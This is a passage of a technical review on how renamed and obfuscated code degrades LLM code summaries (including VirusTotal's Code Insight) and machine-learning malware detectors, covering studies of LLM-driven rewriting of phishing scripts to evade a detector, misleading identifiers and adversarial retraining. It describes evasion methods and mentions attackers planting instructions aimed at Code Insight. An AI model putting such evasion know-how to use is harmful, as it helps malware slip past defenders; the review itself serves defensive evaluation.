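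The paper describes four ways of replacing names: neutral placeholders such as `var1`, strings of look-alike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and names that suggest the wrong behaviour. It pools the results for the summaries into one figure.

They also replaced word overlap with ratings from GPT-4o, which compared each summary with a reference description and scored it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as capturing the code's intent and staying faithful to its behaviour. The table shows the ratings before and after the names changed, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

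| Model | ClassEval, single methods | ClassEval, whole class | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9 → 44.6 | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 55.9 → 49.6 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.0 → 48.1 | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Scores for whole classes fell by about 19 points on average, and scores for contest solutions by about three. The four models scored almost the same on well-named classes but were 18 points apart once the names were removed, so a test on clean code alone would have hidden this difference. GPT-4o, which also judged the summaries, fell furthest, so any bias towards its own summaries was too small to prevent this.

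One of the ClassEval classes implements the game Minesweeper. When the code had names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o recognised the game and explained how a player wins. Without those names, it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and increments to neighbouring cells, and never mentioned a game. Nothing in the logic ties those numbers to mines, though a person who knows Minesweeper might still recognise the pattern.

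The paper's contest example is different. Here it is with every name replaced:

```python
def f(a):
    a = list(a)
    b = len(a)
    for c in range(b):
        d = min(a[c], a[b - 1 - c])
        a[c] = d
        a[b - 1 - c] = d
    return "".join(a)
```

The loop takes a character from near the start of the text and its counterpart from near the end, and writes the alphabetically earlier one in both places. The result must read the same in both directions, so anyone who follows the logic can tell that the function's purpose is to make a palindrome. Renaming also removes less information from contest code, because its variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval.

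The ClassEval reference descriptions state what the programmer meant the class to do, so an accurate account of the Minesweeper grid would score poorly for leaving out the class's purpose. The 19-point fall is good evidence that models get worse at identifying purpose, but it does not show how often they wrote something false. The pooled figure also doesn't separate the effect of missing names from that of misleading ones.

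A second experiment in *When Names Disappear* separates the effects of look-alike and misleading names, though the task was to predict a program's output rather than summarise it. On 96 of the harder contest programs, look-alike names reduced accuracy the most for all four models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 68.7% with look-alike names, but only to 82.3% with misleading ones. Look-alike names are long strings of near-identical characters, which are hard to tell apart. That difficulty, as distinct from lost or false meaning, may also explain some of the decline in summary quality.

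Le, Pham and colleagues also found signs that models sometimes recall a familiar program instead of reading it. They changed the inputs so that the correct outputs would change too. GPT-4o still gave the benchmark's old output for 13 LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, five with look-alike names and two with misleading names. A familiar name seems to help the model retrieve a remembered answer. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) also describes reliance on memorised patterns in its review of earlier work. A model that does well on public code may therefore do worse on a new malicious program, which it cannot recall.

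### Newer models and generous judges

Tang, Sarikayak and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller effect in *Agent4cs*. The Agent4cs system summarises large collections of code, with one model writing the summaries and another suggesting improvements. They ran it with seven models on six open-source repositories, then again after randomising names and removing documentation, and describe the drop in performance as minimal.

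How small the drop looks depends on the measure. One test scored how closely each summary matched the meaning of the programmer's description. When the code was obfuscated, GPT-4.1's score barely changed, from 0.672 to 0.671, while GPT-5's fell from 0.650 to 0.612 and GPT-4o's fell from 0.624 to 0.530. Four language models also graded the summaries from 1 to 4. Even on obfuscated code, all four gave GPT-5's summaries at least 3.84, while GPT-4o's received between 3.08 and 3.90.

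These judges compared the summary with the code, whereas the judge in *When Names Disappear* compared it with a description of the code's purpose. A faithful line-by-line account can score well against the code but badly against the description, which may explain much of the disagreement. The newer models may also be better at summarising such code.

The high grades also call for caution because human graders did not always agree with the language-model judges. Three software developers gave Qwen3-8B's summaries of the clean code an average of 1.92, while the four judges gave the same model between 3.74 and 3.98. The developers agreed much better with the judges about the larger models, giving GPT-5 3.72. But Tang and colleagues report no human grades for obfuscated code, where mistakes would be hardest to spot. They also removed names and documentation together, so it is unclear how much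 of the drop came from removing names.

### Code Insight and the analyst who reads it

All of this code was harmless, but VirusTotal's Code Insight summarises files that may be malicious. VirusTotal (2023) explained at launch that the model received only the file's content, without any antivirus results. Its summaries can therefore contradict the scanners. In one launch example, nine antivirus engines had flagged a script that Code Insight correctly described as installing Postman CLI, a developer tool. VirusTotal also warned that the model could make errors of judgement and expected attackers to develop new forms of evasion, so it wanted an analyst to oversee the results.

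A few weeks later, VirusTotal's *VT Code Insight* (2023) compared the service to a productive junior analyst whose first assessments help people choose which files to examine. Its example of why purpose is hard to infer was code that downloads and runs a file, which could belong to an ordinary installer or to malware. Without more context, the model might infer the wrong purpose. Names are among the few things in a file that seem to show its purpose, but in a malicious file the attacker chooses them.

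Attackers began trying to confuse Code Insight as soon as VirusTotal announced it. By May 2023, VirusTotal had seen many demonstrations, including instructions addressed to the model, but no malware from a real attack that was built to mislead it. The service has since grown a great deal. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) recommends Code Insight for checking "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent.

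*Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how Code Insight summarises compiled programs without giving the model the whole file. A first stage extracts the program's entry points, the outside functions it uses, informative text strings and summaries of selected functions, and Google's Gemini writes one report from that material. In a one-day test on 9,981 Apple programs, antivirus engines flagged 67 and Code Insight classified 164 as malicious. Manual review confirmed that 30 of the antivirus detections were false alarms from Microsoft's engine. The paper gives no error rate for the 164, so the test shows that the summaries can be useful but not how often they are wrong.

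One report from that day covered a file that posed as an add-on for Adobe Lightroom and contained functions with meaningless placeholder names such as `sub_41e564`. Code Insight still reported that the file took over functions inside Lightroom, displayed its own window on top of the app and hid its text strings, and it listed credential theft among the likely purposes. An expert confirmed that the file stole Adobe passwords. VirusTotal chose this example to present the service at its best, but the example shows that a model can recover a malicious purpose without the programmer's function names.

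### Vague summaries and wrong ones

A summary that leaves a script's purpose unclear can still be useful as a warning. If Code Insight described a script as "reads several files, combines their contents and sends the result to a server", an analyst would want to know which files and which server. The obfuscation itself can also be worth reporting. VirusTotal (2025) lists obfuscation tricks among the things Code Insight looks for in SVG images, which can contain scripts.

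A fluent but wrong summary gives no such warning. Suppose the same script called its main function `sync_preferences`, and the model wrote "Synchronises the user's preferences with the company's server". Every action in the script fits that description, so an analyst with hundreds of files to get through would probably move on. VirusTotal's page layout could make this worse, since in 2023 the site began showing only the first sentences of each report by default. Those sentences are likely to state the script's purpose, the part of a summary that *When Names Disappear* found most dependent on names.

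A summary that misses a program's purpose and one that invents a false purpose can get the same benchmark score, because both differ from the reference summary. A fall of 20 points may therefore reflect either error. For security work, a tester would need to count false statements separately.

Low confidence is unlikely to be a reliable sign that a misleading name has caused a wrong answer. In the output-prediction study from the first section, Le and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that small models gave to their own words. Compared with wrong answers given under meaningless names, wrong answers given under misleading names had higher confidence on 24 tasks and lower confidence on 26.

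An error in a summary can also affect other results. VirusTotal's customers can search the reports, and the company's example was a search for files that Code Insight had described as keyloggers, programs that record what someone types. That search would miss a keylogger that Code Insight had described as harmless. In VirusTotal's tool for malware analysts, the analyst can correct each summary before storing it. VirusTotal explained in 2025 that every later request then includes the stored summaries. This improves later answers if the analyst catches the mistakes, but an error that the analyst accepts becomes context for the next function.

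Some systems have no analyst checking the output between steps. The agent in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) starts with functions that call no others, and asks a model to name and summarise each one. It includes those names and summaries when it asks about those functions' callers, then uses the results to match the program to known attack techniques. A false summary of one small function could affect the summary of every function that calls it, directly or indirectly.

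### What is known about malicious code

Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, asked models to explain both obfuscated and malicious programs. GPT-4 explained 87% of obfuscated JavaScript samples correctly, and the basic treatment, which included replacing names, made the explanations only slightly worse. However, those samples were harmless, and the basic treatment also moved text strings elsewhere in the program. A vague explanation could also easily pass, because GPT-4 graded each one without seeing the code, by deciding whether it and an approved explanation described "roughly similar functionalities".

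One of Fang and colleagues' malicious examples was an Android virus that steals text messages. They decompiled it, which left the code without meaningful names, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both explained the theft correctly. GPT-3.5's answer mentioned the permission `RECEIVE_SMS`, a name that Android defines and the virus writer could not have changed. Malware usually has to use operating-system features to do its damage, which gives a summariser evidence that the Minesweeper class did not contain. Removing names may therefore harm summaries of malware less than the ClassEval figures suggest.

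A model can describe code correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. Fang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the code of KratosKnife, a system for controlling infected computers. GPT-4 correctly explained that some encryption functions saved the encrypted code in separate files. When asked whether that explanation showed malicious behaviour, it incorrectly answered that the functions replaced the original files. Quintero and colleagues similarly report that Code Insight accurately described a component of a legitimate decompiler and then judged it malicious. A test of summaries should therefore grade the description and the verdict separately.

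The largest gap in the evidence is still the effect of misleading names in malicious code. The 2026 experiments above with altered names used harmless programs, and the malware agent's designers did not plant false names in the programs it analysed. The nearest evidence comes from the task of cleaning up obfuscated code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept about ten misleading names in its cleaned-up version in one condition, but none in another where the false names came from malware vocabulary.

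None of these studies isolates the effect of renaming on summaries of malicious code. A study that did so would keep each malicious program's behaviour fixed, change only its names, and have experts count the false statements in the summaries. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) already pairs real Android apps with threat reports by security companies, and those reports could serve as the reference descriptions.

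## Malicious JavaScript detectors facing obfuscated and rewritten scripts

Malware classifiers, unlike summarisers, have been tested directly on malicious code. Many of these tests use JavaScript, which websites run in their visitors' browsers. A malicious script can copy a password as the visitor types it, or send the browser to a page that installs malware. Many published detectors combine static analysis with a trained classifier.

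A malicious JavaScript detector can treat obfuscation as a sign of malice and flag harmless scripts that their owners have obfuscated. It can also miss a malicious script that an attacker has rewritten to look ordinary. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation* (Ren, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) measured both errors using standard obfuscation tools. A year later, a security company used a language model to rewrite scripts and focused on missed malware.

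### How much harmless code is obfuscated

Most minified or obfuscated JavaScript is harmless. Developers routinely *minify* their scripts, deleting spaces and comments and shortening names, so that pages load faster. In *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, Moog, Demmel and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise minified and obfuscated code. They found one or the other in 68.6% of scripts from websites, 8.7% of scripts from npm packages and 29% to 73% of malicious scripts. With website scripts as the baseline, learning that a script is minified or obfuscated multiplies the odds that it is malicious by between 0.4 and 1.1, which is close to no evidence of malice.

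The kind of transformation is more informative. Moog and colleagues found that harmless code mostly had basic minification, whereas malicious scripts more often had scrambled names and text strings. *Nowhere to Hide* (Ngan, Konkialla and Shafiq, 2022) cites an earlier count in which 38% of scripts on popular websites were minified and under 1% were obfuscated in the narrower sense. A detector that treats heavy obfuscation as suspicious would therefore be right fairly often, but it would wrongly flag the small share of harmless scripts whose owners obfuscate them to protect their code.

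### Four detectors, six kinds of obfuscation

Ren and colleagues tested four detectors from the research literature. Each detector passes features of a script to a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the trees then vote on the result. The malicious scripts came mainly from a public malware collection, and the harmless ones from a research dataset and popular websites. The detectors were trained on 10,000 scripts of each type, as collected.

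The test set had 5,000 other scripts, half of them malicious. Ren and colleagues ran each detector on the originals, then on six altered versions. One version had scrambled names and strings, one had flattened control flow, one had added dead code, and one was minified. The fifth had "self-defending" code, which stops working if someone reformats it, and the sixth had code that interferes with a browser's debugging tools. The table shows error rates in per cent, first on the originals and then averaged over the six versions.

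| Detector | What it reads | Malware missed | Harmless scripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUJO | Short runs of tokens | 0.3 → 1.9 | 13.5 → 80.4 |
| ZOZZLE | Features of the syntax tree | 0.6 → 10.0 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| JAST | Short runs of syntax-tree nodes | 0.2 → 6.7 | 0.2 → 21.5 |
| JSTAP | Syntax-tree nodes linked by control and data flow | 0.5 → 22.3 | 0.0 → 0.5 |

(The paper prints 5.9 for JAST's missed malware, but its six separate figures average 6.7.)

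The same alterations caused different errors in different detectors. CUJO flagged every harmless script that had scrambled names and strings, and every one with added dead code. JSTAP, which uses the most information about a program's logic, produced few additional false alarms but missed more than a fifth of the malware. Analysing control and data flow did not protect it, because obfuscation changes those too.

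Minification had a different effect from the other alterations. It barely changed the false-alarm rates of CUJO (14.3%) and JAST (1.3%), but it hid 29.4% of malware from JSTAP, more than any other alteration did. This is probably because the harmless training scripts included many minified ones from websites, so the detectors had learned to associate minification with harmless code.

Ren and colleagues could not be sure which of the original scripts attackers or website owners had already obfuscated, so the left-hand figures describe scripts as found in the wild. The scripts date from 2015 to 2017, so the exact rates would differ on today's web, but the test still shows how differently four detectors can respond to the same change.

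Ren and colleagues also tried ZOZZLE's features with four other learning methods, and concluded that obfuscation affects them all the same way, mainly by hiding malware. Their numbers for one method, naive Bayes, don't fit that conclusion. Its false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 36.6% with scrambled names and strings, and to 45.8% with dead code. In both cases it missed less malware than before.

### When obfuscation becomes the answer

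Training builds a decision tree from the tests that best separate malicious examples from harmless ones. An obfuscation tool leaves similar structures in every script it processes, such as a long list of encoded strings and a routine to decode them. If all the malicious examples have been through the tool and none of the harmless ones have, a test for those structures separates the two groups perfectly, so the tree needs no tests of what the scripts do.

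Ren and colleagues built this training set, obfuscating only the malicious scripts, and tested the detectors on all four combinations. The table gives the percentage of scripts that each detector classified correctly, averaged over the six kinds of obfuscation. Each test used the same kind of obfuscation as the training.

| Detector | Harmless, original | Harmless, obfuscated | Malicious, original | Malicious, obfuscated |
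|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUJO | 88.2 | 14.3 | 82.6 | 100 |
| ZOZZLE | 99.6 | 19.8 | 55.4 | 100 |
| JAST | 100 | 16.7 | 23.6 | 100 |
| JSTAP | 100 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 100 |

When only the malicious training scripts were obfuscated, JSTAP flagged 81% of harmless obfuscated scripts and missed 86% of malicious scripts in their original form. A developer who tested it on data with the same imbalance would see none of these errors, because JSTAP classified such data perfectly. When Ren and colleagues obfuscated only the harmless scripts instead, JSTAP made the opposite errors, missing 86% of obfuscated malware and flagging 78% of harmless scripts in their original form. CUJO did better than JSTAP on malware in its original form, so it must have learned something besides the obfuscation.

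Real training sets are less skewed than this, but they can be skewed in the same direction. Ren and colleagues point out that most of the malware in JSTAP's original training data was obfuscated, and that the harmless scripts used different techniques. They suspect that the high accuracy reported for such detectors depends partly on that difference.

JSTAP's ten most important features when it was trained on original scripts had no overlap with its ten most important when it was trained on scripts with scrambled names and strings. Neither list's top feature has any obvious connection with malice. For the original scripts, it was a pattern that usually indicates using a member of an object, and for the scrambled scripts, it was a pattern that usually indicates defining an object.

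A small share of obfuscated scripts can still produce many false alarms. If 0.5% of a million harmless scripts were obfuscated, a detector that flagged 80% of those 5,000 would raise 4,000 false alarms. That is four times the total for the whole million at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In later work on packages, *CASHEWS* (2026), which describes a tool that prepares npm packages for a language-model scanner, warns that patterns such as obfuscation also occur in harmless packages and are not evidence of malice by themselves.

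### Obfuscated training data and larger models

One fix is to add obfuscated scripts, both malicious and harmless, to the training set. When the same obfuscator had processed every training and test script, three of the four detectors missed at most 0.6% of the malware on average and flagged at most 1% of the harmless scripts. CUJO improved but still missed 13.7% of the malware. When the test scripts came from a different obfuscator, error rates returned to roughly what they had been without obfuscated training data. Ren and colleagues call this kind of retraining a palliative.

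The test was harsher than it needed to be. Each detector was trained on one kind of obfuscation and tested on another, in all 30 possible pairings. A company would more likely train on a mixture, and a detector trained on five kinds might do better on a sixth.

Pre-trained code models did worse. Ren and colleagues used three of them, including CodeBERT, to turn each script into a list of numbers for a random forest to classify. With all three, the classifier made almost no errors on original scripts, but it flagged between 69% and 78% of harmless obfuscated scripts as malicious on average. Minification again had little effect, with false alarm rates between 3% and 9.4%. The three models were not adapted to the task, so the result is weak evidence of how a model trained specifically to detect malware would perform. They are also far smaller than current language models.

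### Commercial scanners

Ren and colleagues then submitted malicious scripts to VirusTotal and reported the results for eight antivirus engines that had been accurate on the originals. These engines missed 0.8% of the original scripts on average, but 34.2% of the minified versions and between 40.4% and 50.5% of the other versions. False alarms were rare, except that four engines flagged more than 13% of the harmless scripts with self-defending code.

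This shows that simple tools could hide known malware from commercial products, but it doesn't show that the failures came from trained models. Some of the engines used signatures, which are stored patterns from known malware. The scripts were several years old, so the companies had plenty of time to write signatures for them, and a signature that matches an exact file fails after any edit. The eight engines are also not independent tests, because four of them never differ by more than nine scripts out of 1,462 on any version, which suggests that they share technology.

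Obfuscation can also make a trained detector miss its targets without causing many false alarms. Ngan and colleagues tested a detector of *fingerprinting* scripts, which identify visitors from their browser settings. One part of the detector analyses a script's syntax tree, and another monitors the script as it runs. Two obfuscation tools packed the whole program into a text string that the script decodes and executes, which shrank the tree from 637 nodes to 93 in one example. The syntax-tree part missed every fingerprinting script obfuscated with these two tools, but it never flagged more than 0.2% of the other scripts, whichever tool was used. It seems to have defaulted to the more common answer because it had so little left to analyse. The runtime part missed none of the fingerprinting scripts from one of the two tools and 2.3% from the other.

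### Rewriting malware with a language model

Standard obfuscation tools leave marks that defenders know. To avoid those marks, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering, had a language model rewrite existing malicious scripts. It tested the rewritten scripts on the company's own deep-learning detector and reported the work in *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* in December 2024.

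In each round of the search, the language model produced several versions of a script, each with a different kind of rewrite, such as renamed variables, split strings, added dead code or a function written another way. A behaviour check discarded any version that behaved differently from the original. The detector scored the rest, and the version whose score fell most went into the next round. The search used each kind of rewrite at most once per script.

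This attack changed the detector's verdict from malicious to harmless 88% of the time on a few hundred malicious scripts. The success rate counts whole scripts, so it is easier to interpret than the word-level rate for the function-name summariser. But it assumes the attacker sees the detector's exact score after every attempt, not just a verdict. Unit 42 also gives no figure for rewrites chosen at random, so we can't tell how much of the 88% came from the language model and how much from using the detector's scores to choose rewrites.

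The behaviour check matters because a rewrite counts as evasion only if the script still works. Unit 42's tool simulates several paths a script might take and lists the resulting actions, such as redirects, page changes and network activity. The article doesn't give the number of rewrites that failed.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, Gabbireddy and Saha (2026) tested whether cross-site scripting attacks still work after being rewritten. In these attacks, an attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script to other visitors. When a language model rewrote 100 such scripts, only 15 behaved as before in a real browser. Extra training on rewrites that had kept their behaviour raised this to 22. Even fixed rules preserved the behaviour in only 88 of 200 cases. These scripts are short and easy to break, and a stronger model might do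 much better, but a study that didn't check whether rewritten scripts still worked could count many broken ones as successful evasion.

### One script, step by step

Unit 42 traced the detector's score for one script that stole login details on a phishing page. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the last column converts it to odds because changes very close to 1 are hard to see.

| Version | Score | Odds that the script is malicious |
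|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99999976 | About 4.2 million to 1 |
| Unneeded whitespace removed | 0.99843687 | About 640 to 1 |
| Text strings also split | About 0.91 | About 10 to 1 |
| Variables also renamed | 0.00757749 | About 1 to 130 |

The detector's score fell from 0.91 to 0.008 when the variables were renamed, but this doesn't show that renaming alone fooled the detector, because the changes were cumulative. The renamed script had already lost its whitespace, and some of its text strings, including a web address, were no longer in one piece. Splitting strings also affects more than readability, because it changes how the program stores its data.

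The odds make the earlier steps look much more important. Removing whitespace divided them by about 6,500, splitting strings by about 60 and renaming by about 1,300. Unit 42 describes the first step as a very slight decrease, which is true of the score but not of the odds. (A detector's score need not be an accurate probability, so the odds are only another way of reading its output.)

Renaming variables alone would probably have failed. Renaming was available from the start, and each round of the search kept the version with the lowest score. The first round kept whitespace removal, so the version with only its variables renamed presumably scored at least 0.998. The second round added string splitting instead of renaming, so removing whitespace and renaming together probably left the score at 0.91 or higher. These inferences may not hold if the behaviour check rejected the renamed versions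 in those rounds, or if the model happened to generate less effective names. Renaming seems to have worked so well in the third round because the other changes had already removed much of the evidence.

The new names, such as `a` for `strMainDomain`, didn't suggest anything harmless. Unit 42 attributes the script's high starting score to its close resemblance to malware in the training set, so the old names may have been signs of a known family of phishing scripts. If so, removing them was enough, and the attacker didn't need to add misleading ones.

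Thirteen companies' scanners on VirusTotal flagged the original script, but none flagged the final version, even four days later. Unit 42 takes this as evidence that an attack designed for one detector transfers to others. However, the test covered only one script, and some of the thirteen scanners may have relied on signatures that almost any edit would break. The commercial engines in the 2023 study missed a third of malicious scripts after minification alone.

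### Text entropy as a signal

Unit 42 argues that rewritten scripts look more natural than the output of an obfuscation tool, and supports this with a measurement of *text entropy*, which is the amount of randomness in a text. The usual formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the text made up of the i-th character, and the sum covers every character that occurs. A text that repeats one character has an entropy of 0 bits per character. One that uses two characters equally often has 1 bit, and one that uses 64 equally often has 6. Ordinary English has a little over 4, because a few letters do most of the work. Encoded strings use their characters more evenly, so they tend to raise the entropy of a script.

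Unit 42 made two altered versions of each script in a random set, one with a language model and one with Obfuscator.io, a popular tool, using similar techniques. The language model's versions stayed much closer to the originals in entropy, so a filter that looks for unusually random text would have more trouble finding them. The comparison doesn't show how well any detector did on the two sets, and a script with normal entropy can still look odd in other ways.

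High entropy is also an unreliable sign of obfuscation. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique that can write any JavaScript program using only six characters. The entropy of the result is at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits per character, so it looks less random than ordinary text. A campaign that combined this technique with other methods infected 269,552 web pages in a month. Zhou and colleagues, who built a deobfuscation tool, measure the entropy of the syntax tree as well as the text.

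A detector that learns to treat high entropy as a sign of malice can also become outdated. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. One tool, SAP, classifies packages by statistical features of their contents. Its decision-tree version caught 87% of malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The researchers explain that SAP had learned to associate high entropy with malware, but attackers then moved to short, plain code. Across all years, 80.3% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique.

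Entropy can account for only part of that fall. Over the same two years, the share of malicious packages with encoded content dropped by about 11 percentage points, from 16.6% to 5.3%, while SAP's detection rate dropped by 48 points. SAP also caught barely a quarter of the packages with obfuscated strings, which should have been easy to detect if it relied mainly on randomness. The same study's broader explanation seems stronger: the newer malware was so small and simple that SAP's features could no longer distinguish it from harmless code.

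Packj, another of the tools, ignores how the code is written and flags packages according to the sensitive system functions they call. It caught 86% of the malware with obfuscated strings, but it also flagged more than 6,200 of the 7,288 harmless packages, because ordinary software calls the same functions.

Code from a language model can have recognisable features. Microsoft's *AI vs AI: Detecting an AI Obfuscated Phishing Campaign* (2025) describes a real attack that hid its code in an image file and disguised it with business vocabulary. A language model had probably obfuscated the code. Microsoft detected and blocked the campaign. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft blocks phishing scam which used AI-generated code to trick users*, the signs of a model's involvement included long-winded names and generic comments. These signs could help an analyst, but they would make a poor rule for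 a detector because ordinary developers now use language models too. A detector that learned to treat such code as malicious would repeat the mistake that Ren and colleagues found with obfuscation.

### Retraining on the rewritten scripts

Unit 42 then had the language model produce 10,000 rewritten versions of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, and added these to its detector's training set. Detection of real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%.

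Splitting the scripts by date strengthens this test. The retrained detector faced scripts that attackers had written later, so the result can't come from recognising its own training examples. It also had to handle real attackers' changes, not just more of the model's rewrites. Unit 42 suggests that the rewritten scripts made the detector less sensitive to surface changes. One script it caught in November 2024 closely resembled a phishing script from May 2022 but added a new function that sent the stolen login details through the messaging service Telegram.

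The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the article doesn't give the detection rate before retraining or make clear whether the 10% increase is relative or in percentage points. From a hypothetical starting rate of 60%, the new rate could be 66% or 70%. The article also gives no false positive rate, and the 10,000 extra malicious examples may have made the detector more likely to label any script malicious.

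Unit 42 doesn't report the effect of adding 10,000 scripts altered by an ordinary obfuscation tool, so the benefit may not depend on using a language model. It also doesn't report running the attack again on the retrained detector, as Srikant and colleagues did with their summariser, so we don't know how far the 88% fell. Palo Alto Networks was testing its own product and now uses a detector retrained this way in its web filter.

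Independent evidence comes only from neighbouring tasks. Gabbireddy and Saha added model-written scripts to the training set of a cross-site scripting detector, and its F1 score went from 0.9981 to 0.9978, whether they added all the generated scripts or only those that had kept their behaviour. This hardly contradicts Unit 42's result, because the detector was almost perfect to begin with and the generated scripts were a tiny part of the training data. The test scripts also came from the same collection as the original training scripts, so the test contained no new attacks and couldn't measure resistance to them.

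The evidence for the attack itself is stronger. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) cites a separate group's 2025 report that rewriting individual functions with a language model fooled a trained malware detector up to 91% of the time. The Android study uses such rewrites as training data, much as Unit 42 did. Adversarial training has since been tested on live data in a detector of malicious Python packages.

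## A detector of malicious Python packages, before and after adversarial training

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main public registry of Python code. Anyone can upload a package, and a malicious one may steal passwords as soon as a programmer installs it. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find such packages, attacked it with rewritten malware, and retrained it on some of that malware. They then ran both versions on 80 days of real uploads. Unlike Unit 42 with its JavaScript detector, they also reported a new attack on the retrained version and counted its false alarms.

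### What the detector measures

A separate program first reduces each package to a list of numbers, and the detector works from that list instead of the code itself. The features described in the paper add up to 384 numbers. The largest group, 215 of them, counts calls to functions that malware often uses, such as those that contact a server, open a file, run a system command or decode data.

Five more numbers are counts of suspicious behaviours, which are sequences of these calls. The program takes the calls from the syntax tree, replaces each with its category, and looks for certain categories in a certain order. If a package reads details of the computer and later contacts a server, that counts as information stealing, even if it makes other calls in between. A legitimate crash reporter could match the same pattern, so a match suggests malice but doesn't prove it.

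The remaining features describe the package's structure (its length, its file types, whether it runs code during installation) and its text. Some count web addresses or measure the entropy of strings. Twelve detect known obfuscation patterns, and another twelve describe the *identifiers* (the names of variables, functions and classes). So only a small part of the input measures names directly, although renaming could also affect the call counts if it hides a sensitive function from the program that counts the calls.

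Montaruli and colleagues added the call counts, behaviours and obfuscation patterns to the features used by SAP, the tool whose detection of npm malware fell sharply between 2021 and 2023. Of the three kinds of tree-based model they tried, XGBoost performed best. It builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds their outputs into a score.

### Six transformations and a search without gradients

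The attack combines six transformations.

| Transformation | What it does | Readability-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Stores a string in encoded form and decodes it when the program runs | No |
| Binary arrays | Stores a string as a series of byte values | No |
| Data reordering | Splits a string and reassembles it when the program runs | No |
| Renaming identifiers | Gives a sensitive function or module another name | Yes |
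| Useless code injection | Adds comments, spaces or statements that have no effect | Yes |
| API obfuscation | Writes a function call in a different but equivalent form | No |

The first three apply to web addresses, IP addresses and system commands. Renaming is narrower here than in the experiments on summarisers, because it covers only the modules and functions that matter for security, not ordinary variables.

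The gradients that Srikant and colleagues relied on are no use against decision trees. Suppose a tree tests whether a package makes more than three network calls. Going from one call to two changes nothing, but going from three to four may make the score jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide a search. Also, even an attacker who knew which 384 numbers would fool the model would still need a working package that produces them.

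Montaruli and colleagues therefore used a black-box search guided by the detector's scores, as Unit 42 did, although a registry has little reason to publish such scores. The search applies most transformations only once, but it can add useless code repeatedly because the amount needed isn't known in advance.

The altered packages also have to remain malicious. Montaruli and colleagues checked the transformations with unit tests and on some real malware. This check is weaker than running every altered package, though their fixed rules are less likely to break a program than a language model rewriting it freely.

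### Recall before and after retraining

The laboratory test used MalwareBench, a 2023 collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. Montaruli and colleagues divided it into fifths, trained on four, tested on the remaining one, and averaged the results over all five arrangements. The table gives recall in per cent at a false positive rate of 1%. It also includes GuardDog, an open-source scanner with hand-written rules, for comparison.

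| Detector | Original malware | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 6.63 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 69.14 | 4.60 |
| Random forest | 90.54 | 12.10 |
| XGBoost | 95.27 | 24.30 |
| XGBoost after adversarial training | 95.64 | 86.81 |

Each fifth contains about 638 malicious packages. XGBoost caught roughly 608 of them before the attack and 155 after it, an attack success rate of about 75%. The retrained version caught about 554 when Montaruli and colleagues ran the search again with it as the target, so it wasn't just recognising the examples it had trained on.

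They describe the improvement as a 2.5-fold increase in robustness. The number fits if we divide the gain by the starting value:

(86.81 − 24.30) / 24.30 ≈ 2.57

Recall after retraining is therefore about 3.6 times what it was before, because the 2.57 is the increase relative to the original recall. The share of altered malware that the detector missed fell by a larger factor, 5.7, from 75.70% to 13.19%.

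We can't tell from these results how much harm renaming does. Encoded strings and rewritten calls change more than readability, and the search could combine them with new names and useless code. Montaruli and colleagues don't report results for each transformation alone, so the fall of 71 percentage points can only be attributed to the whole set. I would guess that renaming accounts for a small part of it, because many features count calls and few describe names.

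Part of the retrained model's rise to 86.81% may come from recognising rewritten code rather than malware. Montaruli and colleagues altered only the malicious packages, both in training and in the test. Ren and colleagues showed with JavaScript that a detector trained this way can learn to treat obfuscation itself as the sign of malice. Montaruli and colleagues' model also has twelve features designed to detect the transformations they used.

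That shortcut would cause false alarms on harmless packages that use the same techniques. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PyFEX*, give the example of legitimate Python code protected with a tool such as PyArmor. Testing the retrained detector on obfuscated harmless packages would have shown how much it relied on the shortcut.

### Eighty days of uploads

From October to December 2024, Montaruli and colleagues collected 122,398 releases from PyPI. They labelled them using public databases of malicious packages, checked by hand whatever their detectors flagged, and counted 354 malicious releases. Any malware that these checks missed would count as harmless, so the true recall may be lower than the figures below.

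They also varied the amount of adversarial training, adding between 10% and 100% of the altered packages to the training set. The table shows three of the eleven versions.

| Altered packages in training | Malicious releases caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 112 | 1,210 | 16.67% |
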